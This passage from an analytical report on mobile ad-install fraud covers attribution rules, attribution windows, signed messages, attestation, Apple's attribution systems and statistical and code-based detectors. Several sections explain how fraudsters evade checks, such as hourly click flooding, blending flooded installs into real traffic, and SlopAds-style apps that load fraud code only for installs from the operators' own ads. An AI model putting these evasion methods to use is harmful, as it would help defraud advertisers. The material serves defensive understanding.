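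An and colleagues work out how much damage this does when two networks have the same pattern of click times. Suppose both wait equally long, and let *x* be the chance that a delayed report still arrives before the install. By symmetry, each network gets the credit for half of the installs in which at least one report arrives in time, or ½[1 − (1 − *x*)²]. A network that stopped waiting and reported at once would win at least whenever its rival was late, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. Both will keep waiting only if

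½[1 − (1 − *x*)²] ≥ 1 − *x*, which means *x* ≥ 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

Equal delays don't change the order of the clicks, so the right network gets the credit whenever both reports arrive in time. This happens with probability *x*², which in the worst case is 0.586², or about 0.34. In another 49% of cases, only the wrong network's report arrives in time, because the report for the later click came too late. In the remaining 17%, both reports are late and nobody gets the credit.

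If the networks have different patterns of delay between click and install, attribution accuracy can fall almost to zero. A network whose users nearly always install two hours after clicking can wait to report the click until just before the install, and so take credit from rivals whose clicks actually came last.

An and colleagues propose a *peer-validated* rule, under which a network can't raise its own credit by changing when it reports. A network's click must come before the install, but beyond that its credit depends only on its rivals' clicks. With two similar networks, A gets the credit if B's click is older than B's median click, and B gets it if A's click is older than A's median. A therefore gains nothing by waiting, and gets no credit if it waits until after the install.

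| A's click | B's click | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | Old | A, correctly |
| Old | Recent | B, correctly |
| Old | Old | Both |
| Recent | Recent | Neither |

The four rows are equally likely, so the rule credits the network with the true last click in three cases out of four, an accuracy of 0.75. An and colleagues prove that, for similar networks, no rule can be more accurate if it also makes honest reporting each network's best choice whatever the others do. But this figure counts the third row as a success, even though the advertiser pays twice. In the fourth row, the advertiser pays nobody. The payments balance over many installs, but it may be hard to explain to a network why it earned nothing for an install that came a few seconds after its click.

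The improvement also depends on how many networks compete. Simulations by An and colleagues used click times from four real ad platforms. With two similar networks, the last-click rule identified the right one 71% of the time on average, a little less than the new rule's 75%. The best delay was around 20 seconds. With five networks, the last-click rule was right 16% of the time and the new rule 47%.

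The model assumes each network reports one real click, so it leaves out click flooding and click injection. An and colleagues say a variant that counts only each network's first valid report would also deter networks from reporting the same click repeatedly. Neither version stops a network from inventing clicks. A flooder that reported a click from every phone would meet the rule's only condition on its own report, and would be paid whenever its rivals' clicks were old or missing. The rule also requires the advertiser to know the usual pattern of click times. An and colleagues leave open how to stop networks from distorting that pattern over time.

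### Sharing the credit

Even when clicks are reported perfectly, an advertiser can spend its money badly, because several ads may have contributed to one install. *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018) models an advertiser that buys ads at auction from two publishers with overlapping audiences, and uses the credit each publisher receives to decide how much to bid for its ads. A person who sees one ad responds with probability *γ*. A second ad from the same advertiser works with probability (1 + *d*)*γ*, where *d* is negative if it adds less than the first.

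If *γ* = 10%, *d* = −0.5, and 100 people see both ads, the first ad brings 10 installs and the second brings 5. Under the last-click rule (Berman's "last touch"), the first publisher gets credit for 10. But if it had shown nothing, the second publisher's ad would have brought 10 installs by itself, so the first publisher added only 5 to the total of 15.

Let *v* be the value of a response to the advertiser, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*₁ the chance that a person visits the first publisher. Under last-touch credit, the advertiser bids *γv* at the first publisher and *γv*(1 + *p*₁*dv*) at the second. The advertiser discounts only the second bid for the overlap. It buys too many ads, and publishers that people visit early benefit. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that the rule favors whoever comes last. The result depends on Berman's assumption that people respond right after seeing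 an ad. If they waited, the second ad could get credit for responses to the first.

Berman compares this with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. Each member's share is the average of what it would add across every order in which the members could join. In the example, either publisher adds 10 installs if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so each gets credit for 7.5.

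In Berman's model, when second ads add less than first ones, last-touch credit is never the most profitable option for the advertiser. Either the Shapley value or ignoring attribution always does better. The Shapley value beats both alternatives when one publisher gets few enough visits. The differences are fairly modest, though. Even in the worst case, every method leaves the advertiser with more than 85% of the profit it could make with full information, whereas an advertiser that pays for click flooding gets nothing for that money.

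In principle the Shapley value would solve that problem too. A flooder's false clicks add no installs in any order, so its share is zero. But to calculate the shares, the advertiser has to know how many installs it would have had without each network, which its records don't show. If it estimates this from reported clicks, the false ones can distort the estimate. An and colleagues likewise criticize most research on dividing credit for assuming that the reports are accurate and complete. Later refinements, such as the "counterfactual adjusted" Shapley value that *Shapley Meets Uniform* (Singal and colleagues, 2022) proposes, still need reliable information about what people saw and did.

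### How far back to look

The attribution window can change which ad gets the credit more than the choice of rule does. MNTN, which sells ads on streaming television, by default credits a TV ad with an install for up to 30 days after someone in the household saw it. AppsFlyer allows at most 72 hours for such ads. The two systems have exchanged data since June 2026, so an advertiser can see different install counts for the same campaign in each. The window also affects spending, because MNTN can use the app data to decide where its ads run next, as Rijo (2026) reports in *App installs from TV ads get 30 days of credit in MNTN*.

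Apart from the window, the two systems differ in how they match and credit ads. MNTN matches ads to installs by household, while AppsFlyer requires the phone to be on the same internet connection as the television and may credit another ad that ranks higher in its system. But the window alone can produce a very large gap. Suppose a TV ad reaches a million households, and 0.1% of them would install the app in any given week without it. The ad causes another 500 installs, 400 within three days and the other 100 within a month. The campaign costs $10,000, and no other ad could get the credit.

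| | Installs the ad caused | Installs that would have happened anyway | Total credited | Cost per credited install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour window | 400 | 429 | 829 | $12.06 |
| 30-day window | 500 | 4,286 | 4,786 | $2.09 |

The true cost is $20 for each extra install. Both windows make the ad look better than it is, especially the longer one. Extending the window from three days to 30 adds 100 installs that the ad caused and 3,857 that it didn't. Coincidental installs grow in proportion to the length of the window, while installs caused by the ad level off.

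MNTN defends its 30-day default as the most common standard in digital marketing, and as long enough to collect the data needed for statistically sound decisions. It tells advertisers who want a more conservative comparison to shorten it. But if most of the extra data consists of coincidences, it makes the count steadier without making it a more accurate measure of what the ad did.

There is no single standard for how long after a click an ad can get the credit. AppsFlyer lists default windows of seven days for Meta, 14 for X, 28 for Snapchat and 30 for Apple Search Ads. In December 2021, AppsFlyer cut its maximum window for ads that people see but don't click from seven days to 24 hours in cases where it can match the phone's identifier. Google's *About conversion windows for App campaigns* also gives a one-day window for views, and an image ad counts as viewable if half of it is on the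 screen for one second. An advertiser that compares networks on their default settings is partly comparing the lengths of their windows.

Shortening the window doesn't stop a determined flooder. With a one-day window, the flood of 10 million clicks would earn about $2,300 instead of $16,000. But the network could send a new flood every day and still collect $16,000 by the end of the week. The advertiser would also stop crediting honest networks for users who took two days to decide.

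## Proving that the install happened

An advertiser wastes its money if there was no install, however fairly it divides the credit. The measurement partner learns of an install only from the tracking code's message, so anyone who can imitate that message can fake an install.

### What is real in a fake install

The cheapest way to fake an install is *install spoofing*, which the industry usually calls SDK spoofing. It requires no phone, because a fraudster's server sends the measurement partner the messages that a newly installed app would send. Adjust's *What is SDK spoofing?* notes that the same method can also fake events after the install.

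Andreas Naumann, who was Adjust's head of fraud, recalls in *How ad spoofing became the new fraud threat* that early fake messages came from data centers and often contained nonsense. During 2017, he saw fraudsters begin collecting details of real phones through apps they controlled, or through their own code inside other companies' apps. They then sent the fake messages through those same phones. The phone, its internet connection and the data describing it were real, but its owner had never installed the advertised app. Postbacks made this easier because they arrived almost at once and showed the fraudsters which fake messages had counted.

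MarTech's *Adjust launches solution to battle new evolution of ‘SDK spoofing’* reports Adjust's estimate that spoofing could account for up to 80% of a campaign's installs. This figure is a worst case, and Adjust was launching a remedy for spoofing at the time.

An *emulator* is a program that imitates a phone. A fraudster can run the real app on it, so the real tracking code reports an install on a phone that doesn't exist. Emulators often leave technical traces or behave too regularly. Device farms avoid the technical traces by using real phones. Hayet explains in *Immediate fraud risks within iOS 14 and SKAdNetwork* that the operators reset each phone's identity so that it looks like a new one.

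People who install an app for a reward leave better evidence still, because they use their own phones and their own store accounts.

| | Message from the real app | Download from the store | Real phone | Person present | Interest in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed message | No | No | At most as a relay | No | No |
| Emulator | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Device farm | Yes | Usually | Yes | A worker or a script | No |
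| Paid user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little or none |

The technical defenses test the first three columns.

### Encryption and signed messages

Tracking code sends its messages over an encrypted connection, like the one browsers use for bank websites. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing a message in transit, but the server accepts connections from anyone. Adjust's *SDK signature* warns that encryption does not stop people from sending "fraudulent install or event data". Encryption also failed to keep the message format secret, because fraudsters could install an app on their own phones and read the traffic there.

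Measurement partners responded by having the tracking code sign each message. In simplified form, the code calculates

*s* = *H*(*k*, *m*, *n*),

where *k* is a secret stored in the app, *m* is the message and *n* is a value that the code uses only once. The function *H* mixes them so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from *s* to *k*. The measurement partner also knows *k*, so it repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the result differs. Changing the message makes the signature wrong, and sending an old message again fails because its *n* has already appeared.

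A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the secret. But every installed copy of the app contains that secret, including the copy on a fraudster's phone, so the protection depends on hiding it well. Adjust says that nobody can predict, reuse or forge its signatures, while Adex's *SDK Spoofing* points out that people can take any software apart with enough effort. Adex's view seems safer, since Naumann himself recommended that app makers periodically replace their secrets and stop accepting old ones, which would have little point if secrets never leaked.

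Fraudsters can also get false data signed without stealing the secret. Adex describes how they alter the app while it is running so that it passes false values to the tracking code. The code then signs a $50 purchase that nobody made, and the signature is valid because the real code produced it.

Many advertisers may not be getting the protection they have installed. Adjust accepts all messages unchecked until the advertiser switches enforcement on. It recommends waiting about two attribution windows (14 days by default) after releasing an updated app before doing so, because some people will have downloaded the old version and not yet opened it. Enforcement for events after the install has a separate setting. On Android, fraudsters can still spoof the app's traffic until the advertiser also registers the fingerprint of the certificate that identifies its app.

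### Receipts from the store

The app store can confirm a download independently of the ad network and the app. AppsFlyer's *Implement Apple App Store (itunes) install validation* describes how the company checks iPhone installs with Apple. If Apple reports that an install is invalid, AppsFlyer rejects it and sends no postback to the network. Apple holds the signing key, so reverse-engineering the advertised app doesn't help a fraudster forge a valid receipt.

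AppsFlyer's figures for news and social media apps show that forged receipts are still common, though the figures include only the forgeries it caught. The check also has a gap because Apple sometimes supplies no receipt data. AppsFlyer then counts the install as valid for this test, although its other filters may still block it. Rejecting these installs would deny networks payment for some genuine users.

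Purchases also have receipts, which Google and Apple both sign, according to Singular's *In-App Purchase Validation FAQ*. Unity warns that someone may use one valid receipt many times, so the advertiser has to ask the store whether the receipt is genuine and also check that it belongs to this user and has not appeared before. Neither step helps with registrations or completed levels, because the store issues no receipts for them.

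For Android installs, Singular built a tool that examines the exchange between Google Play and the phone during a download. Singular's co-founder Gadi Eliashiv would not tell AdExchanger which signals the tool uses, because fraudsters read the trade press. Like the secret in the tracking code, this method is less effective once fraudsters know how it works.

### Attestation by Google and Apple

A receipt records a download, but it may not show what kind of device is running the app. Google and Apple address this with *attestation*, a signed statement about the app and the device. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes a service that checks whether a request comes from the genuine app, installed by Google Play, on a certified Android phone, so an emulator or an altered app should fail the check.

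9to5Google (2024) reports that Google was making the service rely more on keys held in the phone's hardware on Android 13 and later. Google also said it would adjust its verdicts when it saw signs of "excessive activity or key compromise". So hardware keys can leak too, but Google can respond without waiting for every developer to update an app.

In Apple's version, App Attest, an app creates a key in the *Secure Enclave*, a protected part of the device's chip, and Apple confirms that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. The app then signs its requests with that key. A counter rises with each signature, so the developer's server can spot a repeated request. Each copy of the app has its own key, so stealing one doesn't expose the others.

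According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, an altered app on an ordinary iPhone can't produce valid signatures, but someone who has modified the operating system might get around this. Apple's main worry is that one such phone could serve many fake users. The accepted answer in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, describes a phone that runs the genuine app only to produce attestations for fake copies running elsewhere.

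To help developers find these phones, Apple provides an approximate count of the keys created on each device over 30 days, which *Secure your apps with App Attest* calls a fraud metric. The count should also expose crude device farms. If a phone reinstalls the taxi app 20 times a day and creates a new key each time, it will reach 600 keys in 30 days, while an ordinary customer's phone creates one or two.

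Limiting how often one phone can earn money matters more than requiring a real phone. Suppose a farm buys a phone for $100 and collects $2 per install. At 20 installs a day, the farm recovers that $100 in two and a half days. If each advertiser pays only once per phone, the farm has to defraud 50 advertisers to recover it, not counting wages and electricity.

Google and Apple deliver these results to the app developer's own server. The results protect the advertising budget only if the developer uses them to decide which installs to pay for. Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone.

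### A genuine install without a customer

Suppose a network has promised the taxi company ordinary users at $2 each. The network offers a woman six cents to install the company's app. She taps the network's ad on her own phone, downloads the app from the official store, opens it once and deletes it.

When someone who has no use for a taxi installs the app, the tracking code signs a true report, the store has a record of a real download, and attestation confirms that a genuine app is on a genuine phone. Every check gives the right answer, and the company pays $2 for the install. A signature proves where a message came from, but it doesn't show whether the person wanted the app.

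Adjust says in its documentation that the signature library "isn't an anti-cheating engine" and can't stop users from exploiting bugs in an app. If the taxi company pays for completed registrations and its app accepts the same phone number twice, the tracking code will correctly sign both registrations.

### How Apple reports an install

Apple's AdAttributionKit builds on an older system, SKAdNetwork. According to *Explaining SKAdNetwork* (Rijo, 2026), the older system appeared in March 2018, but advertisers paid it little attention until April 2021, when Apple began requiring consent for tracking. AdAttributionKit arrived with iOS 17.4 and also covers app stores run by other companies.

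The two systems work in much the same way:

1. The ad network signs the details of an ad with its own key.
2. Another company's app shows the ad, and the phone records that it was seen or tapped.
3. The user installs the advertised app and opens it.
4. The phone picks the winning ad, normally the one tapped most recently.
5. After a delay, the phone sends the network a report with Apple's signature.

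Apple publishes the key for checking its signatures but keeps the signing key secret. Advertisers and networks can therefore verify a report but can't forge one, so a network can't claim an install by sending a click report from a server. In Branch's *How does SKAdNetwork protect against fraud?*, another measurement company predicted a large drop in "stupid fraud", such as basic click flooding.

To protect privacy, Apple lets the advertised app describe the user's behavior only with a *conversion value*, a number from 0 to 63 whose meaning the advertiser chooses. In an example from Apple's *Meet AdAttributionKit*, a user who watches a first video gets 38 and one who uploads a video gets 42. The phone sends the first report after a random delay of 24 to 48 hours, which makes the report harder to match to a particular person. Later reports cover days 3 to 7 and days 8 to 35, and under SKAdNetwork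 they can take up to six more days to arrive.

Apple also withholds details when few people have installed the app through similar ads. Rijo describes four tiers in the current version of SKAdNetwork:

| Tier | Campaign code | App that showed the ad | User's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the largest crowds | Four digits | Named | A value from 0 to 63 |
| 2 | Four digits | Withheld | A value from 0 to 63 |
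| 1 | Two digits | Withheld | Low, medium or high |
| 0, the smallest crowds | Two digits | Withheld | Nothing |

These rules protect users, but they also hide evidence of fraud. The reports don't include the times of the click and the install, so the advertiser can't examine the gap between them. The advertiser also may not be able to find out which small apps supplied a suspicious batch of installs. AdExchanger reported that David Gregson of MoPub, an ad exchange, expected SKAdNetwork to reduce credit theft but make fake traffic easier to disguise.

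### What Apple's signature leaves out

Apple signs the part of the report that identifies the app, the ad network and the campaign, but not the conversion value. The report goes first to the network, which may want its users to look better than they are. The network could change a user's value from 0 to 42 without invalidating the signature. Eliashiv (2020) warned in *Secure SKAdNetwork 2.0* that this could make the whole system "completely untrustworthy".

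Apple later gave advertisers a way to check. Since iOS 15, the phone can send the app's developer an exact copy of the winning report when it sends the original to the network, according to Apple's *Receiving ad attributions and postbacks*. If the network reports 42 and the developer's copy has 0, somebody has changed the value. But developers get these copies only if they ask for them.

AdAttributionKit still doesn't sign the conversion value or the field that distinguishes a tap from a view. Apple's *What's new in AdAttributionKit* explains that the country is unsigned too. A network could therefore pass off an install from a cheap market as one from an expensive market, unless the developer compares copies of the postback.

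The signature doesn't prevent someone from sending the same report twice, either, so an advertiser that checks only the signature would count the install again. Each report has a unique number in its signed part, and Apple's *Verifying a postback* tells recipients to discard duplicates.

False ad views are harder to rule out, because the app that shows the ad tells the phone when each view begins and ends. It could report a view of an ad that nobody could see, and get credit when the user installs the advertised app anyway. Apple limits the damage by giving taps priority over views and, by default, letting a view count for only a day. SKAdNetwork also stores at most 15 views from any one app. Since 2025, an advertiser using AdAttributionKit can shorten that period or ignore a network's views.

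AdAttributionKit appears to have narrowed another gap. Under SKAdNetwork, an App Store page that opens inside another app gets the same priority as a tapped ad and counts for 30 days. Hayet found in tests that an app could open the page without the user tapping anything. Under AdAttributionKit, opening the page counts only as a view, and the user has to tap it to produce a click.

Device farms remain possible under both systems because their phones actually open the app. Hayet warned that operators could reset Apple accounts automatically and run a farm with little human work. On altered iPhones, they could also insert false ad records and shorten the delay before the report. Singular's *Fraud, SKAdNetwork, and iOS 14.5* considered large-scale fraud less of a concern because Apple knows how many phones it has sold and would notice thousands of false accounts, assuming it is watching.

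Both warnings date from the early years of SKAdNetwork and describe what fraudsters could do, but not how often they did it. In an undated report, AppsFlyer called the system "currently" free of fraud, but it inferred this mainly from the companies that supplied most of the ads and acknowledged that it could see only part of the activity.

Apple has left both systems running, though its *SKAdNetwork* documentation directs new app campaigns to AdAttributionKit. AppsFlyer's *Apple Ads now supports SKAN attribution* (2025) notes that Apple's own ads switch to the newer system from iOS 26.2. Adjust's *WWDC26* (2026) reports that Apple announced no significant changes to either system at its June 2026 developer conference.

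Apple has less direct knowledge of a download from another company's app store. The store signs a statement identifying the app and the time of the download and passes it to Apple's system, so Apple's report depends partly on the store's honesty.

### Google's abandoned alternative

Google tried to build a comparable system for Android, the Attribution Reporting API, as part of its Privacy Sandbox project. It was meant to measure ads with less reliance on identifiers that follow a person from app to app. On October 17, 2025, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire the API on both Android and Chrome, citing low adoption and feedback about its expected value. Google is still working with other browser makers on a standard for the web.

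Singular argues that Google was in a weaker position than Apple to impose such a system, because other companies make most Android phones and much of the software is open source. It also blames the noise added to the reports and their lack of detail, which made advertising harder to measure. Android advertisers therefore still rely mainly on measurement partners to assign credit, and on the Install Referrer to confirm when a download from Google Play began.

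## Finding fraud in the data, and how fraud adapts

A stolen install passes the technical checks because the download, the phone and the user are all real. The measurement partner often can't prove that any one click was false. But large numbers of false clicks leave a pattern in the click-to-install times, which an advertiser can use to estimate how much of the traffic from an ad network or one of its sub-publishers is fraudulent.

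### What the click times show

About three-quarters of genuine installs come within an hour of the click, and AppsFlyer's rule of thumb is that 94% come within 24 hours. Flooded installs don't cluster soon after the click. If a flooder reports one click per phone and the attribution window is seven days, the install is equally likely to fall in any of the window's 168 hours, so only one in 168, or 0.6%, comes in the first hour.

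Suppose 70% of genuine installs come within an hour. If a fraction *f* of a source's installs are flooded, the share that comes within an hour is

*s* = 0.70(1 − *f*) + 0.006*f*, so *f* = (0.70 − *s*) / 0.694.

A source with 35% of its installs in the first hour has *f* = 0.50, which means about half of the installs it charges for came from flooding.

Late installs are a more sensitive sign of click flooding. About 86% of flooded installs come more than a day after the click, compared with only 6% of genuine ones.

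| Flooded share | Installs in the first hour | Installs after the first day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 6% |
| 10% | 63% | 14% |
| 20% | 56% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% | 46% |

When click flooding accounts for 10% of a source's installs, the share of installs that occur within an hour of the click falls by only seven percentage points, and a large app or a slow connection could cause the same drop. But the share of late installs more than doubles.

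Click injection, by contrast, produces very short click-to-install times. AppsFlyer's *Click to install time (CTIT)* recommends looking for a cluster of installs 3 to 10 seconds after the click, and Adjust's *What is click to install time (CTIT)?* gives the same range. A single fast install proves little, but hundreds from the same source suggest fraud.

### How a flooder hides

A flooder can get rid of the late installs by sending each phone a new click every day, so that the last click always comes within 24 hours of the install. If it sends a new click every hour, the last click always comes within an hour of the install, and the source passes both tests in the table.

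The extra clicks create a different problem for the flooder, because a smaller share of them lead to installs. In the earlier example of 10 million phones and 8,000 stolen installs, one false click in 1,250 earned money. With daily clicks this falls to one in 8,750, and with hourly clicks to one in 210,000. Adjust's prices for shopping apps imply that roughly one ordinary click in 11 leads to an install, so rates this low are easy to notice. Branch's *click flooding* reports that fraudsters have started limiting their volume to keep the rate plausible, and recommends checking the rate together with the click times.

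AppsFlyer suggests a third check, counting how often a source reported an earlier click for an install credited to another source. A flooder that reports clicks from huge numbers of phones will have many of these uncredited clicks.

Mixing in real traffic weakens all of these signals. Suppose a network delivers 6,000 genuine installs and adds 1,000 flooded ones. Its first-hour share falls from 70% to 60%, which could also happen to an honest network advertising a large game, and it collects an extra $2,000 at $2 per install. If all the flooded installs carry one sub-publisher ID, that ID will stand out when the advertiser looks at each sub-publisher separately. The network can prevent this by spreading the flooded installs evenly over all its IDs.

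Fake clicks are hardest to detect when the fraudster knows who is about to install an app. An app that reads store searches, as Kika Keyboard did, can send its clicks just before the install, so both the timing and the conversion rate look normal. In an interview in AppsFlyer's 2026 fraud report, Puneet Agarwal of the ad-buying company InMobi says the most damaging sources are those with believable click times and device profiles, because they pass the first quality checks but produce nothing of value later.

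Mark Moiseev, who works on partner fraud at the trading company Exness, suggests in the same report comparing each partner's users with organic users and looking harder at the partners that match most closely. This makes sense for credit theft, because a partner that steals organic installs will have users who behave exactly like organic ones. The suggestion goes against the usual practice of rewarding the networks whose users behave best. An honest network that is good at finding enthusiasts would also match closely, so the comparison can only suggest which partners to investigate.

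### Honest sources that fail the test

Any limit strict enough to catch cheats will also catch some honest sources by chance. Suppose an advertiser buys from 1,000 sub-publishers, each with 50 installs, and at 20 of them half the installs come from click flooding. The advertiser rejects every sub-publisher with less than 60% of its installs within an hour of the click.

All 20 cheats fail the test. But with only 50 installs each, about 5% of the honest sub-publishers (47 of 980) also fall below 60% by chance, so 70% of the 67 that fail are honest. If the advertiser refuses to pay any of the 67, it withholds $4,700 from honest sub-publishers to avoid paying $1,000 for flooded installs.

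Waiting until each sub-publisher has 500 installs almost eliminates this bad luck, but fraudsters may not stay that long. *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019) describes fraudsters who quickly abandon publisher accounts with a bad reputation and open new ones. More data also doesn't remove differences between sources that aren't caused by fraud. If one sub-publisher mainly reaches people on slow connections, its installs will still look late after 5,000 installs. The advertiser therefore has to compare sources that advertise the same app to similar users, which leaves fewer installs in each comparison.

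### Why a known rule loses value

A first-hour share of 70% is a good sign as long as nobody is trying to produce it. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study what happens when people respond to the rule that judges them. In their example, a school notices that children with many books at home do well, and starts selecting students by the number of books. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

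They model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that labels each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees the rule and may change an input from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore changes a rejected input whenever some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants the final label to be correct for the original input, so its rule has to account for these changes.

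Suppose an advertiser's approval is worth $2,400 a month to a source, and each point the source adds to its first-hour share costs $80 because it has to buy real traffic to mix in. A half-flooded source at 35% can reach a 60% limit for $2,000, so paying to pass is worthwhile. If the advertiser raises the limit to 66%, passing costs the same source $2,480, which is more than approval is worth. The advertiser should set the limit above the level that separates honest sources from cheats today, by about as many points as a cheat can afford to add.

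Honest sources bear part of the cost. An honest source with a natural share of 60% now has to spend $480 to look better or lose the business. This spending doesn't affect Jury's score in the model, which counts only correct decisions.

Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are simple enough, for example when each extra book has a price. For general costs, no fast method can always get even close to the best rule, assuming P ≠ NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this by showing, under a similar assumption, that no fast method can always find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve. These worst cases may never arise in advertising. In an experiment on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when the spammers changed their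 reviews only a little.

Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. An ad network could send small batches with different click times and see from the postbacks which batches earn money.

### Detectors from research

Clicktok was an attempt to find a signal that fraudsters could not easily remove. Some malware records when a phone's owner clicks on ads and replays the same timing on other phones, so that the false clicks look human. Nagaraja and Shah reasoned that real people rarely repeat each other's timing, so copied timing is a sign of fraud. Clicktok counts clicks in five-minute intervals and breaks the traffic into a small set of patterns. Those that recur often are probably copies.

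To test Clicktok, researchers recorded 217 million ad clicks on a university network between 2015 and 2017 and exposed nearly 9,900 samples of click malware to some of this traffic. The hardest cases were programs that made fewer than five false clicks a day. With one week of Google ad traffic, Clicktok caught 63% of these false clicks and wrongly flagged 0.066% of genuine ones. With 12 weeks, it caught 78% and wrongly flagged 0.019%. Three older methods wrongly flagged between 5% and 14% of genuine clicks in the one-week data.

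In the second version of Clicktok, the ad network plants *bait clicks* with a known rhythm on the user's device and ignores them. Malware that copies the user's activity also copies the bait, and the network recognizes the rhythm when it comes back. Over 12 weeks, this caught 89% of the same low-volume fraud and wrongly flagged four genuine clicks in 100,000. With only a week of data, it did little better than the first version.

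These results are impressive for traffic this sparse, but only 93 of the malware samples were Android apps, and nearly all the rest ran on Windows. Nagaraja and Shah also acknowledge that a fraudster could generate click times that are random enough instead of copying anyone's.

*Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looks for fraud in an app's code instead of its click patterns. Some apps made false clicks look human by generating them at random times and random points on an ad, or by clicking an ad again shortly after the user had clicked it. The code shows where each click's position comes from. A legitimate app passes on the position where a finger touched the screen, while a fraudulent one looks up the size of the ad and picks a random point inside it.

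The tool ClickScanner traces how an app calculates each click and summarizes the result in seven numbers, such as how many random-number functions are involved. A neural network trained only on harmless apps then compresses and reconstructs these numbers. If the reconstruction is poor, ClickScanner flags the app as unlike the harmless ones. The method therefore needs few examples of fraud for training.

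ClickScanner flagged 166 of 20,000 popular apps from Google Play and Huawei's store, and manual inspection confirmed fraud in 157 of the flagged apps, or 94.6%. Of those 157, 115 had passed every antivirus program on the scanning service VirusTotal. The false alarms included games that generate clicks for their own purposes and apps that start an ordinary video automatically. The number of fraudulent apps that ClickScanner missed is unknown.

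Most of the fraud in these popular apps came from SDKs. ClickScanner can't analyze heavily disguised code, or code that a server sends after the app is installed, so a fraudster who knows how it works can keep the suspicious code out of the app.

*When Ad Networks Misbehave* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer tool, which runs apps and waits, to study full-screen ads that appear when someone opens an app in China. Many of these ads open the advertiser's page if the user shakes the phone, and some ad networks set the threshold so low that walking triggers it. In one popular Wi-Fi app, the ads opened while the phone was lying still on a table. The ad network's own SDK determines what counts as a shake and reports it to the advertiser as interest in the ad.

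The same app showed no such ads on an ordinary emulator, because the SDK checks what kind of device it is running on. Wu and colleagues therefore built Adhive, an emulator that imitates a real phone in detail. A language model writes a plausible history of phone use for it. Simulated sensors supply movements too gentle to count as a deliberate shake, so any ad page that opens was not requested by a user.

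In 24-hour tests of 31,823 apps, Adhive found this behavior in 1.7% to 5% of the apps from each of four app stores. Experts examined 100 of the flagged apps and traced every case to an ad network's SDK. The researchers also worked with a large Chinese advertiser, which recovered 4 million yuan (about $600,000) from one network, or 18% of what it had paid that network during the period. The refund is unusually good evidence of fraud because companies don't normally return that much money over a false alarm.

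### SlopAds

Apps can also behave well when someone is likely to be checking them. In September 2025, HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2025) described SlopAds, a group of 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads from Google Play. The apps made money from false ad views and clicks on websites their operators owned.

When a user first opened one of these apps, the app used an attribution service to check where the install had come from. If the user had found the app in the store, it did only what its description promised. If the user had come through one of the operators' own ads, the app contacted their server and downloaded four image files with pieces of a program hidden inside. It put the pieces together, checked for signs of debugging tools or an emulator, and then opened invisible browser windows that loaded and clicked ads.

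This was an effective way to avoid inspection. Security researchers and store reviewers usually download an app directly from the store, so the app would classify the install as organic and commit no fraud, however long the test lasted. Reading the code wouldn't have helped much either, because the fraudulent part wasn't in the app yet. ClickScanner would probably have missed the fraud for the same reason.

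The SlopAds operators could hide their code but not their ad traffic, because they earned nothing unless ads loaded. At its peak, SlopAds offered ad space for sale 2.3 billion times a day, about 60 times for every download the apps had ever had. HUMAN Security noticed odd patterns in this traffic and traced them to a server and more than 300 websites promoting the apps. Google then removed the apps, though the operators were still trying to upload new ones.

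Store review still misses many fake apps. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) describes a single campaign with more than 1,900 apps on over 500,000 devices. That averages only about 260 devices per app, so the campaign's operators lose little when Google removes one.

### Where fraud goes next

When one kind of fraud becomes harder, fraudsters can stop or switch to another. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds inspections to the game between Jury and Contestant and shows when each happens. The price of faking a piece of evidence is the cost of the fake plus the chance of being caught times the loss if caught. People compare this price across everything they could fake, and with the cost of qualifying honestly.

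In one example, a rejected loan applicant can fake an income at a cost of 0.3, fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, or earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6. An applicant caught faking loses another 2. If the lender checks 5% of each kind of claim, the expected cost is 0.4 for faking income and 0.3 for faking assets, so the applicant fakes the assets. If it checks 40% of each, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the qualification.

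With the same numbers, suppose the lender fixes only the problem it can see, checking 40% of asset reports but still only 5% of incomes. Faking assets now costs 1.0, but faking income still costs 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so the applicant switches to faking income. The lender records far fewer false asset reports but still accepts just as many people who don't qualify.

AppsFlyer's 2026 report describes several shifts of this kind. Between early 2025 and early 2026, fraud using emulators fell by 32% in games, while fraud using device farms rose by 72%. AppsFlyer says emulators became easy to catch because game companies collect so much data on how people play. This is plausible and fits the model, since real phones cost more than emulators and fraudsters would use them only if emulators had stopped working.

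But the percentages don't show how much of the fraud moved from emulators to device farms. If emulators produced 1,000 fake installs at first and device farms produced 100, then emulator installs fell by 320 while device farm installs rose by only 72. Some of the measured rise may also have come from AppsFlyer getting better at recognizing device farms.

The evidence on finance apps is harder to interpret. Affiliates are partners that earn a fee for each result and often work through intermediaries. Their share of detected finance fraud fell from 58% to 49% over the period, while the share in organic traffic rose from 35% to 46%. AppsFlyer concludes that fraud shifted as advertisers tightened their checks on affiliates.

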